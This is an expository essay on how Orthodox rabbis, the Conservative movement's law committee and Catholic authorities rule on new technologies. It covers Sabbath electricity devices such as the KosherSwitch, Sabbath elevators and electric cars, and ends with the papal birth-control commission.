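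LED lights fall in the left-hand column. Broyde and Jachter, writing when fluorescent tubes were the main alternative to bulbs, concluded that a lamp without a filament is not a "light" in halakha and has the same status as a fan. *GramaChip Technologies* (2019), from the American kosher certification agency Star-K, instead places fluorescent tubes under the biblical ban with ordinary bulbs. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025), a dissenting responsum, goes further, arguing that electricity itself was never the problem and that most modern devices, including LED lights and computers, do not heat. Computers do get warm, but they have no glowing filament, which was the basis of the ruling on bulbs. The responsum also raises a difficulty for Auerbach's caution, since people are less likely to turn on an incandescent bulb by mistake when hardly anyone owns one. Even so, most Orthodox Jews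 have so far behaved as if a custom does not lapse when its original justification weakens.

A person can trigger a sensor just by walking. In Peninei Halakha, the ruling in these cases depends largely on whether the person wants the result. A pedestrian may pass a security camera, or even a light that comes on automatically, because he is only trying to get down the street. He may not walk up to an automatic door, because he wants it to open. A hotel guest may not enter a room where the lights come on automatically, even if he says he doesn't care about them, because the system exists partly for his convenience. Such rules can cause hardship. A press report in Sefaria's *Religious row as Orthodox Jewish couple sue neighbours* describes Gordon and Dena Coleman, who said that an automatic light in a shared hallway prevented them from leaving their holiday flat on the Sabbath.

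In August 2026 Menachem Perl, head of the Zomet Institute in Israel, ruled against routine Sabbath travel on a driverless metro. Stavisky (2026) reports in *Is it permissible to travel on a driverless metro on Shabbat?* that Perl treated riding the train and operating the system as separate questions, so removing the driver did not settle whether a passenger could board.

### Indirect causation

The most productive idea in this area of halakha is *grama*, or indirect causation. The Torah says not to "perform" melakhah (work) on the Sabbath, and the Talmud infers from this wording that causing work indirectly is not forbidden. Its example is a spreading fire. A person may not pour water on the fire (unless life is in danger) but may put jars of water in its path, so that the heat bursts the jars and the water puts out the flames.

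Taken alone, this would let people do almost anything by a roundabout route. The Talmud also contains a case that points the other way. A farmer who throws grain into the air so that the wind carries off the chaff has broken the Sabbath, although the wind did the separating. In the sixteenth century Moses Isserles, known as the Rema, codified a compromise that allows indirect causation only in cases of great need or loss. He did not say exactly what counts as indirect. Student describes four theories of what makes an indirect act permissible:

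1. Some time passes between the act and its result.
2. The result might not happen.
3. The act is not the normal way of getting that result.
4. The force that produces the result is not already at work when the person acts.

The Hazon Ish applied the idea to milking. Cows suffer if nobody milks them, and dairy farmers would face severe losses. He allowed a farmer to attach the milking machine while the power was off and let a timer start it later. *In Memory of Rav Yisrael Rozen zt”l* (Jachter, 2017) traces this to a case in the Talmud in which a man ties someone up in the desert at night and the victim dies of heat the next day. The Talmud classes this as indirect killing because the sun was not out when the man tied the knots. Similarly, no current is flowing when the farmer attaches the machine.

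Two Israeli organisations turn such arguments into products. Yisrael Rosen founded the Zomet Institute in 1977, and its rabbis and engineers adapt devices for the Sabbath. Levi Yitzhak Halperin led the Institute for Science and Halakha, and his best-known method is removing an obstacle. A beam of light keeps a machine from starting until the user blocks the beam with a shield. In Halperin's view, the user has not caused the machine to start, even indirectly.

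Zomet mostly uses other methods. In one, a scanner checks the position of a switch every few seconds and starts the device if somebody has moved it. In another, the device turns on for a second at regular intervals, and moving the switch keeps it from turning off again. In a third, current flows all the time and the user only raises it. Zomet's "grama phone" uses the first method. Lifting the receiver completes no circuit, but a pulse about every ten seconds detects that someone has lifted it and connects the line. The Israeli army has bought hundreds of these phones for essential matters that are not emergencies.

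Peninei Halakha argues that if a machine starts soon after someone presses the button, that person has used it in the normal way, however the machine is wired. It accepts a burglar alarm that arms itself ten minutes after the owner turns a key, but not an elevator that comes shortly after a call.

### A Sabbath mobility scooter

Many people with disabilities cannot get to synagogue or to a relative's home for a meal without a motorised vehicle. Ynetnews' *Combining technology and Jewish law* describes a woman named Tannenbaum who ran her own jewellery business and played the harp, but "really hit a wall" on the Sabbath because she could not use an ordinary electric vehicle. Zomet's scooter let her go out on the Sabbath too.

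The rider sets the scooter to Sabbath mode before the Sabbath begins. Mobility Scooters Direct's *What is Shabbat Mode on Mobility Scooters?*, a vendor's guide, explains that a timing circuit then delays movement by ten seconds, and that the rider changes the level of a current without switching any component on or off. The design therefore relies on two arguments, that the rider acts indirectly and that the rider raises a current that already flows. Raising an existing current does not count as building under the Hazon Ish's view, and probably does not count as a new creation under Schmelkes's. Kook's view would forbid it, since more current means more fire.

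Zomet Institute and Star-K both limit Sabbath scooters to people who need them. In Zomet Institute's *A “Lift” on an Electric Scooter*, a husband asks whether his wife, who uses a scooter, can take their small children along to synagogue, and whether he can ride too, since she is making the trip anyway. The institute answers that only the disabled person may use the scooter, with a narrow exception for riders who cannot drive themselves. Star-K's rabbinic authority, Moshe Heinemann, gave the manufacturer of a newer scooter detailed rules for programming its Sabbath mode, according to Daat Torah's *The SHABBATTO* (2025). Star-K tested the result and approved it for people who are ill or frail.

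Star-K explains the limit in its article on a similar device for stairlifts. Using electricity indirectly, without fire, heat or light, is generally forbidden because it would degrade the Sabbath, except for an ailing person with no other option. Without that concern, it should be allowed, since even direct use of this kind breaks only a rabbinic prohibition.

Jachter had to apply this reasoning when a former pupil, now a congregational rabbi, asked him about Zomet's wheelchairs and chairlifts. Some of the pupil's congregants needed them, but Joseph Soloveitchik, who had taught Jachter, rejected the theory behind them. Soloveitchik thought the electricity in such a device is already at work when the user acts, whereas the sun has not yet risen. Jachter replied that the natural forces that make the sun rise are also already at work the night before. He then listed the authorities who supported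 Zomet, noted that many Israeli communities had accepted its devices, and encouraged his pupil to permit the devices.

Haredi (strictly Orthodox) writers have argued the opposite. Friedman and Chefetz (2000), in *"Indirect" Chilul Shabbos*, report that Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, one of the most influential authorities on Jewish law in Israel, ruled that using a device built to work by indirect causation is an ordinary direct action. In the case of the jars of water, the fire and water meet by circumstance, but an engineer has arranged every part of the scooter so that pressing the control makes it go. They compare the rider to an archer, who has killed even though the arrow lands later and far away.

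They also ask why only disabled people may use the scooter, since riding it should be either forbidden to everyone or allowed to everyone. This argument is weaker, because the Rema's rule itself depends on need, so a disabled person who acts within it is not being allowed a minor sin. It is harder to answer their practical worry that, although a rabbi can attach conditions to a permission, a company that sells a scooter cannot check who rides it.

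Zomet had earlier asked Moshe Feinstein, the leading authority on Jewish law in America, about telephones and pagers that worked indirectly, for use by doctors. Feinstein replied through his grandson that he did not accept the approach and so could not discuss the devices. Friedman and Chefetz complain that others permitted such devices anyway. Both sides also claim Auerbach's support. Zomet relies on his rulings, but Auerbach's son Shmuel said his father tended to forbid devices that work by removing an obstacle.

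### The Sabbath elevator

A Sabbath elevator runs by itself and stops at every floor for 20 to 30 seconds, so nobody has to press a button. Religion News Service reported in 2009 that an Israeli law passed eight years earlier required buildings with more than one elevator to set one aside for the Sabbath. The great majority of rabbis had approved of Sabbath elevators for decades, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Move to outlaw Shabbat lifts*.

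The remaining problem was the passenger's weight. A heavier car makes the motor draw more power, and on the way down the weight can help generate electricity. Some rabbis therefore forbid the elevator altogether. Halperin allowed people to ride up but not down. Auerbach, Rosen and others allowed both, because the settings are in place before the Sabbath and the passenger has no interest in how the extra weight affects the motor. Peninei Halakha follows this last view but commends people who are stricter.

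In autumn 2009, four of the most senior Haredi rabbis in Israel publicly opposed Sabbath elevators. Karelitz, Kanievsky and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Psak Halochoh* that engineers had shown them that riding in either direction causes actions related to biblical melakhah, and that nobody should rely on an institute's certificate in so serious a matter. Shmuel Wosner, who had long thought that the elevators showed disrespect for the Sabbath, wrote that he now thought they also breached its ordinary prohibitions. Elyashiv added one sentence saying, without giving reasons, that people should not use them up or down.

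New technical facts are a good reason to reopen a ruling, because approval of an older elevator does not necessarily cover one that measures its load. But the statement does not identify which melakhah the passenger performs or explain how, so other rabbis could not test the argument. Nahshoni, in *Rabbi Elyashiv*, quotes the head of Zomet, who was glad that the public "doesn't buy unexplained religious injunctions".

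The four rabbis could not make anyone comply either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On uncertain ground after elevator ruling* (2009) reported that residents of an Orthodox neighbourhood in Manhattan were in no hurry to change their habits. An estate agent there said a landlord could not take the elevators away "just because one person said they can't be used". About six weeks after the ruling, a rabbi of the Belz Hasidic community asked for another discussion. Ynetnews' *Rabbi Elyashiv to authorize Shabbat elevators* then reported that Elyashiv was expected to allow the elevators for elderly, sick and pregnant people.

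Because of the dispute, most Haredi families have avoided tall buildings. More recently, a Jerusalem deputy mayor asked the Sephardi chief rabbi, David Yosef, about approving towers for Haredi residents. Yosef replied, in a letter quoted by Buyitinisrael, that most authorities permit a Sabbath elevator that meets strict conditions. He added that rabbis had no authority to block a building project over the disagreement, and that each resident should follow his own rabbi.

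Engineers have tried to satisfy the objectors. Several rabbis supported a system called Ma'alin Bakodesh, but some withdrew their support after others objected, while still allowing people with medical needs to use it. The latest attempt is a new Sabbath elevator from the elevator companies Electra and Otis. Tzion (2026), in a Hebrew article for Ynet, reports that its mechanisms are meant to cancel the passenger's effect on the machine, and that the first will go into Jerusalem towers of up to 32 floors.

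### The KosherSwitch

The KosherSwitch is a light switch for ordinary homes. In 2015, its inventor, Menashe Kalati, raised more than $45,000 in three days to start manufacturing it, according to the news agency JTA. He called it a "long overdue, techno-halachic breakthrough".

The switch builds on Halperin's method. When it is off, a piece of plastic inside it blocks pulses of light. When the user slides the plastic away, a pulse can get through and turn on the lamp. Kalati added a random test before each pulse. The switch draws a random number below 100 and sends the pulse only if the number passes a threshold, which is also random. If the pulse arrives, the switch repeats the test before turning on the lamp. The company argues that with so much delay and uncertainty, the user has not caused the light in the sense that halakha forbids.

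Student accepts that this satisfies the first two theories of indirect causation, delay and uncertainty. But sliding a switch is the normal way to turn on a light, so it fails the third theory, which Grodzinski, Elyashiv and several others held. It also fails the fourth, which Student attributes to Soloveitchik, because the mechanism is already running when the user moves the plastic. Auerbach's view is again uncertain. He held the third theory, but according to one report, he ruled that an action people perform in a special way only on the Sabbath is not the normal way. Student doubts that this ruling could cover a switch that people would use every week.

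Over many pulses, the randomness also leaves little uncertainty about whether the lamp will turn on. Suppose that each test succeeds half the time, so that one pulse in four turns on the lamp. The chance that the lamp is still off after *n* pulses is then (3/4)ⁿ, or about 6 per cent after ten pulses and 0.3 per cent after twenty. The Orthodox Union's *Is the KosherSwitch Kosher?* (2015) reports that Rabbi Aryeh Leibowitz, who called the invention "brilliant", said the light might in theory stay off until after the Sabbath but in practice comes on after 30 seconds. Rabbi Yair Hoffman, who opposes the switch, asks in The Yeshiva World why anyone should judge certainty by a single pulse and not by the total.

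Kalati's publicity relied on endorsements from well-known rabbis, and several of them objected. Yehoshua Neuwirth wrote that he had never considered permitting such a switch except for a sick person or for security. Student lists four more who denied approving it for common use. Noach Oelbaum's son said his father saw no technical breach of the ban on work but thought the switch desecrated the spirit of the Sabbath. Misquoting a rabbi is a serious matter in a system where authority depends on reputation, since his name may be the only reason many people would trust the product.

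Two senior Haredi rabbis, Aharon Leib Shteinman and Chaim Kanievsky, condemned it without exception. In a letter published in Dei'ah veDibur, they wrote that someone who operates a device that results in melakhah has performed melakhah, however the device works, and they criticised people who help supply such devices even to hospitals. One rabbi asked supporters to imagine the switch wired to an electric chair with an innocent person in it, and asked whether the person who moved the plastic would not be a murderer. The comparison is effective against the claim that the user did nothing. It is less decisive about the Sabbath, because the Talmud's case of the man tied up in the desert shows that an act can be terrible and still count as indirect.

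### The letter and the purpose of the Sabbath

Halakha has rules against keeping only the letter of the Sabbath. Jachter cites Nahmanides, the medieval commentator, who explained that the rabbis banned business deals and similar activities because a person could otherwise avoid every melakhah and still have no real day of rest. Decisors may therefore forbid something as a weekday activity even when it involves no melakhah. The Hazon Ish gave this kind of reason against opening an umbrella. Elyashiv said he would forbid an electric scooter even if someone could run it without breaking any other rule.

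Defenders of workarounds point out that observant homes already use many of them. A columnist in The Jewish Chronicle's *Will we ever see the light* wrote that every Orthodox family he knew controlled its lights with a timer. He also used a Kosher Lamp, whose bulb stays lit while the user turns a cover to hide it, and noted that Jews carry things outdoors within an *eruv*, a symbolic boundary that makes this permissible. Not all of these workarounds depend on a decision made before the Sabbath begins, as a timer does, since the lamp's user darkens the room at will on the day itself.

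It is better to distinguish the devices by their purpose. The scooter lets someone join the communal meals and prayers that the Sabbath is supposed to protect. Zomet similarly says it wants to reduce violations that would happen anyway, not make technology permissible for everyone, according to Israel National News. The KosherSwitch offers a healthy person weekday convenience on the Sabbath. If every appliance in the house had one, the Sabbath would differ little from the rest of the week, except for a short delay when using them.

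Both devices may contain much the same mechanism, so only the rabbis' conditions show what each is for. Halperin's institute restricted its own switch to cases of need partly because a bystander could not tell it from an ordinary one and might conclude that all switches were allowed. Elyashiv had the same worry about emergencies, and preferred that people use an ordinary telephone to save a life, in case the special one made them think they could use it at other times. The Israeli army does the opposite, using grama phones in place of ordinary telephones except in a full emergency.

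Zomet still has to defend the limits it sets on the use of its devices. In July 2026, after people on social media criticized its new grama control for elevators, Perl told Stavisky in a Hebrew interview for Channel 7 that the control was only for people who have difficulty walking and was in no way a replacement for the Sabbath elevator.

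## How a Conservative Jewish committee adopts more than one ruling

Conservative rabbis also write responsa, but a central committee votes on them. The Committee on Jewish Law and Standards belongs to the Rabbinical Assembly, the international association of Conservative rabbis. If six of its 25 voting members support a responsum, it becomes an official position of the movement, however many members vote against it. The committee can therefore approve responsa that contradict each other. On 19 June 2023 it approved one that permits driving an electric car on the Sabbath and another that forbids it.

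### From a question to six votes

Any member of the Rabbinical Assembly can send the committee a question, as can the movement's other organisations. Committee members then write responsa, which they usually call papers. According to the Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law & Standards*, a subcommittee discusses each paper before the full committee hears it, usually at two meetings. Five lay representatives and a cantor also sit on the committee, but only the rabbis vote.

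Revision can take more than a year. Nevins (2012) dated the first version of *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat* to early 2011 and the corrected one to May 2012. He thanked eight rabbis for their comments, including Avram Reisner, who voted against the paper even though Nevins had answered his main objection in the text.

Six votes are less than a quarter of the committee, so four incompatible papers could pass even if nobody voted for more than one. Members may also vote for several. *Electric Cars on Shabbat* (Fine and Leff, 2023) describes a 2015 responsum with two positions on riding a bicycle on the Sabbath. A ban passed by 10 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions, and permission to cycle inside an eruv for a religious purpose passed by 14 to 4. If the same 18 rabbis took part both times, at least six of them supported both positions.

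When the committee has approved several practices, each congregation's rabbi may adopt any of them for the synagogue (Worldmark Encyclopedia, *Conservative Judaism*, 2014). The Rabbinical Assembly expects rabbis to consider the committee's positions but also allows them to decide otherwise. A rabbi who follows none of these positions cannot claim the committee's backing. Tucker (1993), in *A Principled Defense of the Current Structure and Status of the CJLS*, calls losing that backing a sanction that matters a great deal in some circumstances and very little in others.

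### The few rules that bind every rabbi

From 1948, a unanimous committee decision bound all members of the Rabbinical Assembly, though the Assembly refused to punish anyone who ignored one. This gave each committee member a veto over binding rules. Stein describes in *Is There a Standard of Rabbinic Practice Against Intermarriage?* how the arrangement broke down in 1970, when the committee wanted to make ritual immersion compulsory for converts. The only opponent agreed to change his vote, but at the next meeting a member who had missed the first vote refused to support the rule, and more than half the committee resigned.

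In 1972 the Assembly created a separate category, the Standard of Rabbinic Practice. A proposed standard needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present at a committee meeting, then of 80 per cent of the whole committee by post, and finally the approval of the Assembly's convention. Rabbis who break a standard can lose their membership of the Assembly.

Very few standards exist, and none concerns technology. The Rabbinical Assembly's *Ethical Guidelines* list the required practices for conversion and bans on remarrying a divorced person who has no Jewish divorce and on officiating at a wedding between a Jew and a non-Jew. The Assembly's *RA Executive Council Receives Blue Ribbon Commission Report on Standards of Practice* adds that Jewish identity comes only through the mother or through conversion. Tucker explains that these matters need a common rule because people move between congregations,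 so it would make little sense for each rabbi to decide separately who is Jewish or married.

The committee can still change rulings related to a standard while keeping the standard itself. JNS's *Conservative movement broadens inclusion of interfaith families* reports that in June 2026 the committee approved nine rulings on interfaith families and dropped a 1989 policy against congratulating couples who intermarry, but kept the ban on officiating at their weddings.

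### Driving to synagogue in 1950

By 1950 many American Jews had moved to suburbs where they could not walk to a synagogue. Rabbis Morris Adler, Jacob Agus and Theodore Friedman wrote a responsum that dealt with two objections to driving there, that a car uses electricity and that its engine burns fuel. They treated using electricity as a rabbinic prohibition, which in their view gives way to a religious duty. Burning fuel was harder to justify, but they ruled that where a family lived beyond reasonable walking distance, driving to synagogue "shall in no wise be construed as a violation of the Sabbath".

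Conservative rabbis still disagree about what this ruling meant. Fine and Leff read it as permission to drive. Schwartz and Weiner (2023), in *A New Responsum on the Sabbath*, think it was meant to persuade observant Jews to regard drivers as loyal, and to bring more people to synagogue, without giving everyone a general permission to drive. The wording fits Fine and Leff's reading better, although a ruling about how to "construe" an act leaves some room for Schwartz and Weiner's.

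Even the ruling's status is uncertain. A 1958 collection printed it as the majority opinion, followed by three minority papers, but Nevins called it a minority position in a 2012 footnote. The Forward's *Conservative rabbis endorse use of electric cars on Shabbat* reports that most Conservative congregants in the United States drive on the Sabbath, but the movement's rabbis and institutions have largely not accepted the ruling. The Jewish Theological Seminary, which trains Conservative rabbis, does not let its rabbinical students travel by car that day.

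### Electricity in 2012

The committee approved Nevins's responsum by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Nevins defines melakhah as work that makes a lasting change in the physical world. He then compares a device's mechanism and purpose with those of the traditional categories. An electric coffee grinder grinds just as a hand mill does, so it is forbidden for the same reason. A microwave oven works differently from a fire but has the same purpose, so using it is a derivative form of cooking and equally forbidden. Closing a circuit does not in itself fall into any category.

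On electric light, Nevins disagrees with Auerbach about Maimonides' ruling on heating metal "in order to" temper it. Auerbach took the phrase to mean a temperature hot enough to temper the metal. Nevins thinks it plainly describes a purpose, and someone turning on a lamp is not trying to temper anything. The filament also does not burn, and it returns to its earlier state when it cools. He therefore permits lights, fans and elevators.

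The same definition makes him strict about computers. Saving a file leaves a lasting record, so he classes it as writing. He therefore forbids computers, digital cameras and even simple mobile phones, which log their calls. Some other devices break no biblical rule but disturb *shevut*, the duty to rest. He makes exceptions for people who need these devices, such as disabled people who use electric scooters. He also asks communities that already avoid all appliances to keep doing so.

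In *A Dissent Justified*, Reisner (2012) used Nevins's own method to argue against him. People in biblical times lit fires for light as well as for heat and cooking. If a new mechanism with an old purpose is a derivative form of the forbidden work, then turning on an electric lamp is a derivative form of lighting a fire. Reisner added that halakhic rulings often depend on what people can see, and that someone who could make a jar of fireflies light up on command would break the Sabbath by doing so.

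Nevins had replied in the responsum that the ban on fire concerns combustion, which permanently changes the fuel, and that no classical source lists making light as melakhah. His position is consistent, because saving a file makes a lasting change and lighting a lamp does not. But it depends on defining melakhah by lasting change, and Reisner thinks the older purpose of the ban on fire should come first. Learning more about how lamps work would not settle this disagreement.

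### Streaming services in 2020

On 13 May 2020, two months into the pandemic, the committee voted 19 to 3, with 3 abstentions, to let synagogues stream Sabbath services. Heller had begun the responsum, *Streaming Services on Shabbat and Yom Tov* (2020), before COVID-19, when some synagogues were already streaming. He required synagogues to set everything up before the Sabbath and not to record the service. A non-Jew should operate the equipment if anyone had to. The Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Conservative movement allows livestreaming on Shabbat and holidays* reported that the ruling applied only to the current situation and would need to be reassessed afterwards.

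One dissenter, in an opinion published by the Rabbinical Assembly (2020), doubted that life would return to what it had been and wanted the committee to plan for a "new normal". Reisner (2020), in *Zoom Is Not The Way*, agreed with a colleague that rabbis should make Shabbat more distinctive instead of bringing weekday tools into it.

J.'s *Shabbat online?* (2020) reported that five of the six Conservative synagogues it spoke to in the San Francisco area had started streaming before the ruling. Six synagogues in one region cannot show how common this was nationally, but the rabbis' accounts show how it happened. Kol Shofar in Tiburon already had a working group on streaming for people who could not attend, and went online on 21 March. Peninsula Sinai in Foster City had decided to stream before the pandemic and was ordering equipment when it began. Its rabbi, Corey Helfand, said the committee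 was providing a further legal framework "for what people are already doing".

Practice also varied under the ruling. Mark Bloom in Oakland said he was not completely following its conditions, because keeping the community together also mattered to him. At a synagogue in Cedarhurst, New York, Kupchik (2020), in *Reflections on Rabbi Joshua Heller's responsum*, set out some small disagreements with Heller, and the ritual committee unanimously accepted Kupchik's version within a week. David Booth, a committee member from Palo Alto, had abstained from the vote largely because he doubted congregations could meet the conditions. He took no part in streamed services but let his synagogue's other rabbi lead them.

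### Electric cars in 2023

An electric car avoids the engine problem in the 1950 ruling. Fine and Leff argue that anyone who accepts driving a petrol car to synagogue must accept driving an electric one, and that even people who reject the earlier ruling could accept it. They also answer other objections. Rabbis have banned some activities in case people start making repairs, but a car usually needs an expert to fix it. The Sabbath also limits how far a person may travel, so drivers should go no more than about eight miles beyond the built-up area. Finally, the trip must suit the spirit of the Sabbath, as a trip to synagogue does.

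Schwartz and Weiner forbid driving any car on the Sabbath, however it is powered, except to protect life, health or safety, or for certain very important religious duties. They agree that operating an electric car is not melakhah, but they think it violates shevut. They cite Maimonides, who explained that because travel and conversation are limited, even people who never work have a recognisable day of rest. They expect machines to do more and more of everyone's physical work, so a Sabbath that forbids only work may no longer feel like rest. Fine and Leff object that for 73 years the committee has treated shevut as mainly a matter of the Sabbath's spirit, not as an absolute ban on using a vehicle.

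The permissive paper passed by 10 votes to 6 and the restrictive one by 11 to 5, each with 5 abstentions. Both papers list who voted which way, so it is possible to combine the two votes:

| | For the ban | Against the ban | Abstained on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For permission** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Against permission** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Abstained on permission** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only eight of the 21 rabbis voted for one paper and against the other. Three voted for both (The Forward counted two), and seven voted for one but abstained on the other. Leff and Schwartz each abstained on the paper that opposed their own. Many members were evidently judging whether a position deserved a place in the movement, not whether they agreed with it.

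### What written opinions preserve

The vote totals don't show which of a paper's conclusions each rabbi accepted. Reisner was one of the 11 rabbis who voted for Schwartz and Weiner's paper, but he disagrees with its conclusion that driving an electric car is not melakhah. He explained in his concurrence that he voted for the paper because he supported all its other conclusions. Similarly, in his 2012 dissent, he praised much of Nevins's work, including the discussion of motion detectors and key cards, and recommended it even to people who share his view of electric light.

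A concurrence can also explain a vote that looks contradictory. In *Concurring Opinion for the Two Teshuvot on Driving Electric Cars on Shabbat*, Dorff (2023) wrote that he voted for both papers because they addressed different circumstances and audiences. He had avoided driving on the Sabbath since his teens. The record of the 2020 vote shows only that Booth abstained, and his reason is known because he told a reporter.

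Later rabbis can use an argument that lost. In 1950 Arthur Neulander argued in one of the minority papers that electricity could be used on the Sabbath for any purpose that suited the day and was not otherwise forbidden. One could telephone a sick friend, for example, but not a shop. In 2012 Nevins wrote that Neulander's case against treating electric light as fire was still convincing, and 17 members approved a responsum that built on it.

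### Whether the committee has decided anything

A woman who asks whether she may drive her electric car to synagogue on the Sabbath can find an approved paper for either answer. Although the Rabbinical Assembly's *Conservative Movement Issues Conflicting Opinions on Driving Electric Cars* (2023) says the two are "not far apart" in practice, they disagree about whether this trip breaks the Sabbath. The description does fit many other trips, since neither paper lets her drive to the shops and both treat walking as preferable.

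Tucker defends the system with the view, found in classical sources, that God left religious truth indeterminate. A vote is then the best available approximation, and argument should continue after it. He calls this "majoritarianism without authoritarianism", and prefers it to another classical view, that a court's majority inherits the authority of the prophets and dissent must therefore end after the vote. His view is a good reason to tolerate dissent, but it does not explain why the threshold is six. He justifies the threshold by saying that the committee should gather opinion around particular positions, not merely give individuals a platform.

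Tucker takes his practical argument from the legal scholar Robert Cover, who defended the overlapping courts of the United States. When many bodies can make rules, one of them is more likely to try a new idea, and they are less likely to all adopt it at once. The synagogues that streamed early fit this description. The collapse of 1970 also supports Tucker, because it showed the risk of needing everyone on the committee to agree.

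Whoever classifies a paper can determine whether six votes are enough to adopt it. JTA's *What the Conservative rulings on homosexuality really mean* reports that in 2006 the committee adopted opposing papers on homosexuality, and four members resigned in protest. Two more permissive papers received seven votes each but failed because they counted as *takanot*, a category that requires an absolute majority. The Forward's *Gay issues roil rabbis in advance of parley* reports that the Assembly's executive council had earlier let the committee require 20 votes for "momentous" decisions, and that many rabbis learned of the change only when the committee used it.

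Approving both answers helped stricter members. Schwartz and Weiner had met Jews who wanted to stop driving on the Sabbath but whose families or fellow congregants told them they didn't need to, because the movement allowed driving. After 2023 they could point to an approved paper that supported them. The system does less for people who disagree with their rabbi about something a congregation does together. The committee approved streaming by 19 to 3, but Dan Ain, the rabbi of Beth Sholom in San Francisco, had no plans to stream Sabbath services.

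## How Catholic authorities judge a technology

Only the pope and the bishops hold the magisterium, the Catholic Church's teaching authority, so even a unanimous vote by an advisory body doesn't bind them. In the Conservative Jewish movement, by contrast, six votes can make a responsum official even when most of the committee opposes it. The pope and the bishops often ask for advice on technical questions, but they are free to reject it. In 1968, Pope Paul VI kept the ban on contraception although large majorities of a papal commission had recommended changing it.

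### How a question moves through Rome

Questions about a new technique usually come from people who have to deal with it. *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (Ratzinger and Bovone, 1987), which Catholics generally call *Donum Vitae*, explains that bishops, theologians, doctors and scientists had asked the Vatican whether techniques such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF) were compatible with Catholic morality. Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, was then head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, now called the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith.

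Bishops can also send the doctrinal office a formal yes-or-no question. In 2005 the American bishops asked whether Catholics must give food and water, by tube if necessary, to patients in a vegetative state. The office answered yes in 2007. It made exceptions for patients whose bodies cannot absorb the food and for cases where feeding causes significant physical discomfort.

Before answering, the office may consult bishops, theologians and the pontifical academies, which are permanent bodies of scholars in fields such as science and medicine. Sometimes the pope appoints a temporary commission instead. The office then drafts a text and the pope approves it, as John Paul II did with *Donum Vitae*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Vatican Statement*. The pope can also write in his own name, even on subjects nobody has asked about. A papal document has authority from the day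 it appears, unlike a decisor's ruling, which gains authority as other rabbis accept it.

### What each kind of document asks of Catholics

Catholics owe different responses to different Vatican documents. *Lumen Gentium* (1964), a text of the Second Vatican Council (the 1962–1965 meeting of the world's bishops), sets out the main grades of response. Catholics owe full and final assent to teachings that the Church regards as infallible, such as a doctrine that a pope solemnly defines, but no pope has defined one about a technology.

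Most teaching is of a lower grade, which theologians call ordinary magisterium. The council asks Catholics to give it a "religious submission" of mind and will. They should presume that the teaching is right, try to understand it and live by it, even though the Church does not claim it is infallible. Its weight depends on the kind of document, how often popes have repeated the teaching and how firmly they word it. An encyclical, a formal letter in which the pope teaches in his own name, ranks high. An instruction or note from the doctrinal dicastery ranks lower, although the pope's approval makes it part of his ordinary teaching. A statement by a pontifical academy or a commission is only advice and has to persuade by its arguments.

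A single document can mix these grades. In *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the work of theologians, Ratzinger's office acknowledged that some Church interventions combine firm principles with judgments about changing circumstances, and that these judgments have sometimes had deficiencies. Under the instruction, a theologian who has serious difficulties with such a text may raise them with the authorities but should not campaign against it in the press.

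Popes and dicasteries also leave much of the application to others. The American bishops, for example, turn Vatican teaching into directives for Catholic hospitals, including a ban on offering IVF. Individual Catholics apply the teaching through conscience, their judgment of whether a particular act is right. Paul VI let each couple judge whether they had serious reasons to delay having a child, but not which methods they could use. The Church expects Catholics to form their consciences by its teaching, so an appeal to conscience does not by itself override a rule.

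### The birth-control commission

Pius XI condemned contraception in 1930. His successor, Pius XII, accepted that couples with serious reasons to avoid a pregnancy could restrict sex to the infertile days of the month. Neither ruling clearly covered the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in the United States in 1960. It put no barrier between sperm and egg, and it stopped ovulation with hormones like those the body makes during pregnancy. John Rock, a Catholic doctor who had helped to develop the pill, argued that it merely extended the infertile days. But Pius XII had already said in 1958 that taking such a drug to prevent conception was a form of sterilisation, though a woman could take it to treat an illness.

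In March 1963 John XXIII appointed a commission of three laymen and three clergymen to help the Vatican prepare for international debates about population. He died that June, and his successor, Paul VI, enlarged the commission to about 60 people by late 1964 and to more than 70 in 1966, when he added a group of cardinals and bishops. By then it also included doctors, demographers, economists and several married couples. Paul VI had kept the subject off the agenda of the Second Vatican Council, so the commission was the main official body debating it.

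Two of the commission's members, Pat and Patty Crowley, led the Christian Family Movement in the United States. They brought letters and survey answers from Catholic couples, many of whom said that restricting sex to infertile days had failed to prevent pregnancies or had strained their marriages. Catholic Answers' *The Myth of the Birth Control Commission* defends the Church's teaching but agrees that such accounts moved many of the commission's theologians. It also notes that the discussion had shifted from how the pill works to whether contraception was wrong at all.

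Marcelino Zalba, a Spanish Jesuit on the commission, asked what would become of the millions of people the Church had sent to hell if the rule was invalid. Patty Crowley asked him whether he really believed that God had carried out all his orders. Zalba's question was central to the dispute because, if the commission was right, the Church had for generations wrongly told married people that they were committing a grave sin.

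Conscience (2018), a magazine that campaigns for a change in Catholic teaching on contraception, reports that 30 of the 35 lay members and 15 of the 19 theologians voted for change. When the bishops voted in June 1966, nine said contraception was not intrinsically evil, three said it was, and three abstained. Germain Grisez, a moral theologian who worked with the minority, later complained to Mann, in *New documents reveal inner workings of papal birth control commission*, that the usual history had been "shaped by people who were pro-contraception", and he released papers of his own to correct it. But Catholic Answers, which shares his view of contraception, also says most of the theologians favoured change, so the dispute is more about how the majority formed than whether it existed.

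### The rival reports

The majority's report argued that couples may need contraception to have a fulfilling marriage, including sexual fulfilment, and to have only as many children as they can care for properly, according to Global Sisters Report. Its main philosophical move was to hold that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but that each sexual act within it need not be. The report did not approve of every method, and it offered "objective criteria" for choosing between them, which Fehring examines in *An Analysis of the Majority Report "Responsible Parenthood"*. For instance, a couple should choose a method that is no more drastic than their reasons require and has as few drawbacks as possible.

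John Ford, an American Jesuit, and a handful of other commission members wrote a defence of the existing teaching on contraception. People later called it the minority report, though Catholic Answers notes that it was never an official commission document. Ford's group relied heavily on the Church's past teaching. Anglican bishops had accepted contraception in 1930, the same year Pius XI condemned it. The group argued that if the Church reversed its position, it would be admitting that the Holy Spirit had guided the Anglicans better than the pope. They also warned that once Catholics separated sex from procreation, they would struggle to explain what was wrong with other sexual acts the Church condemned.

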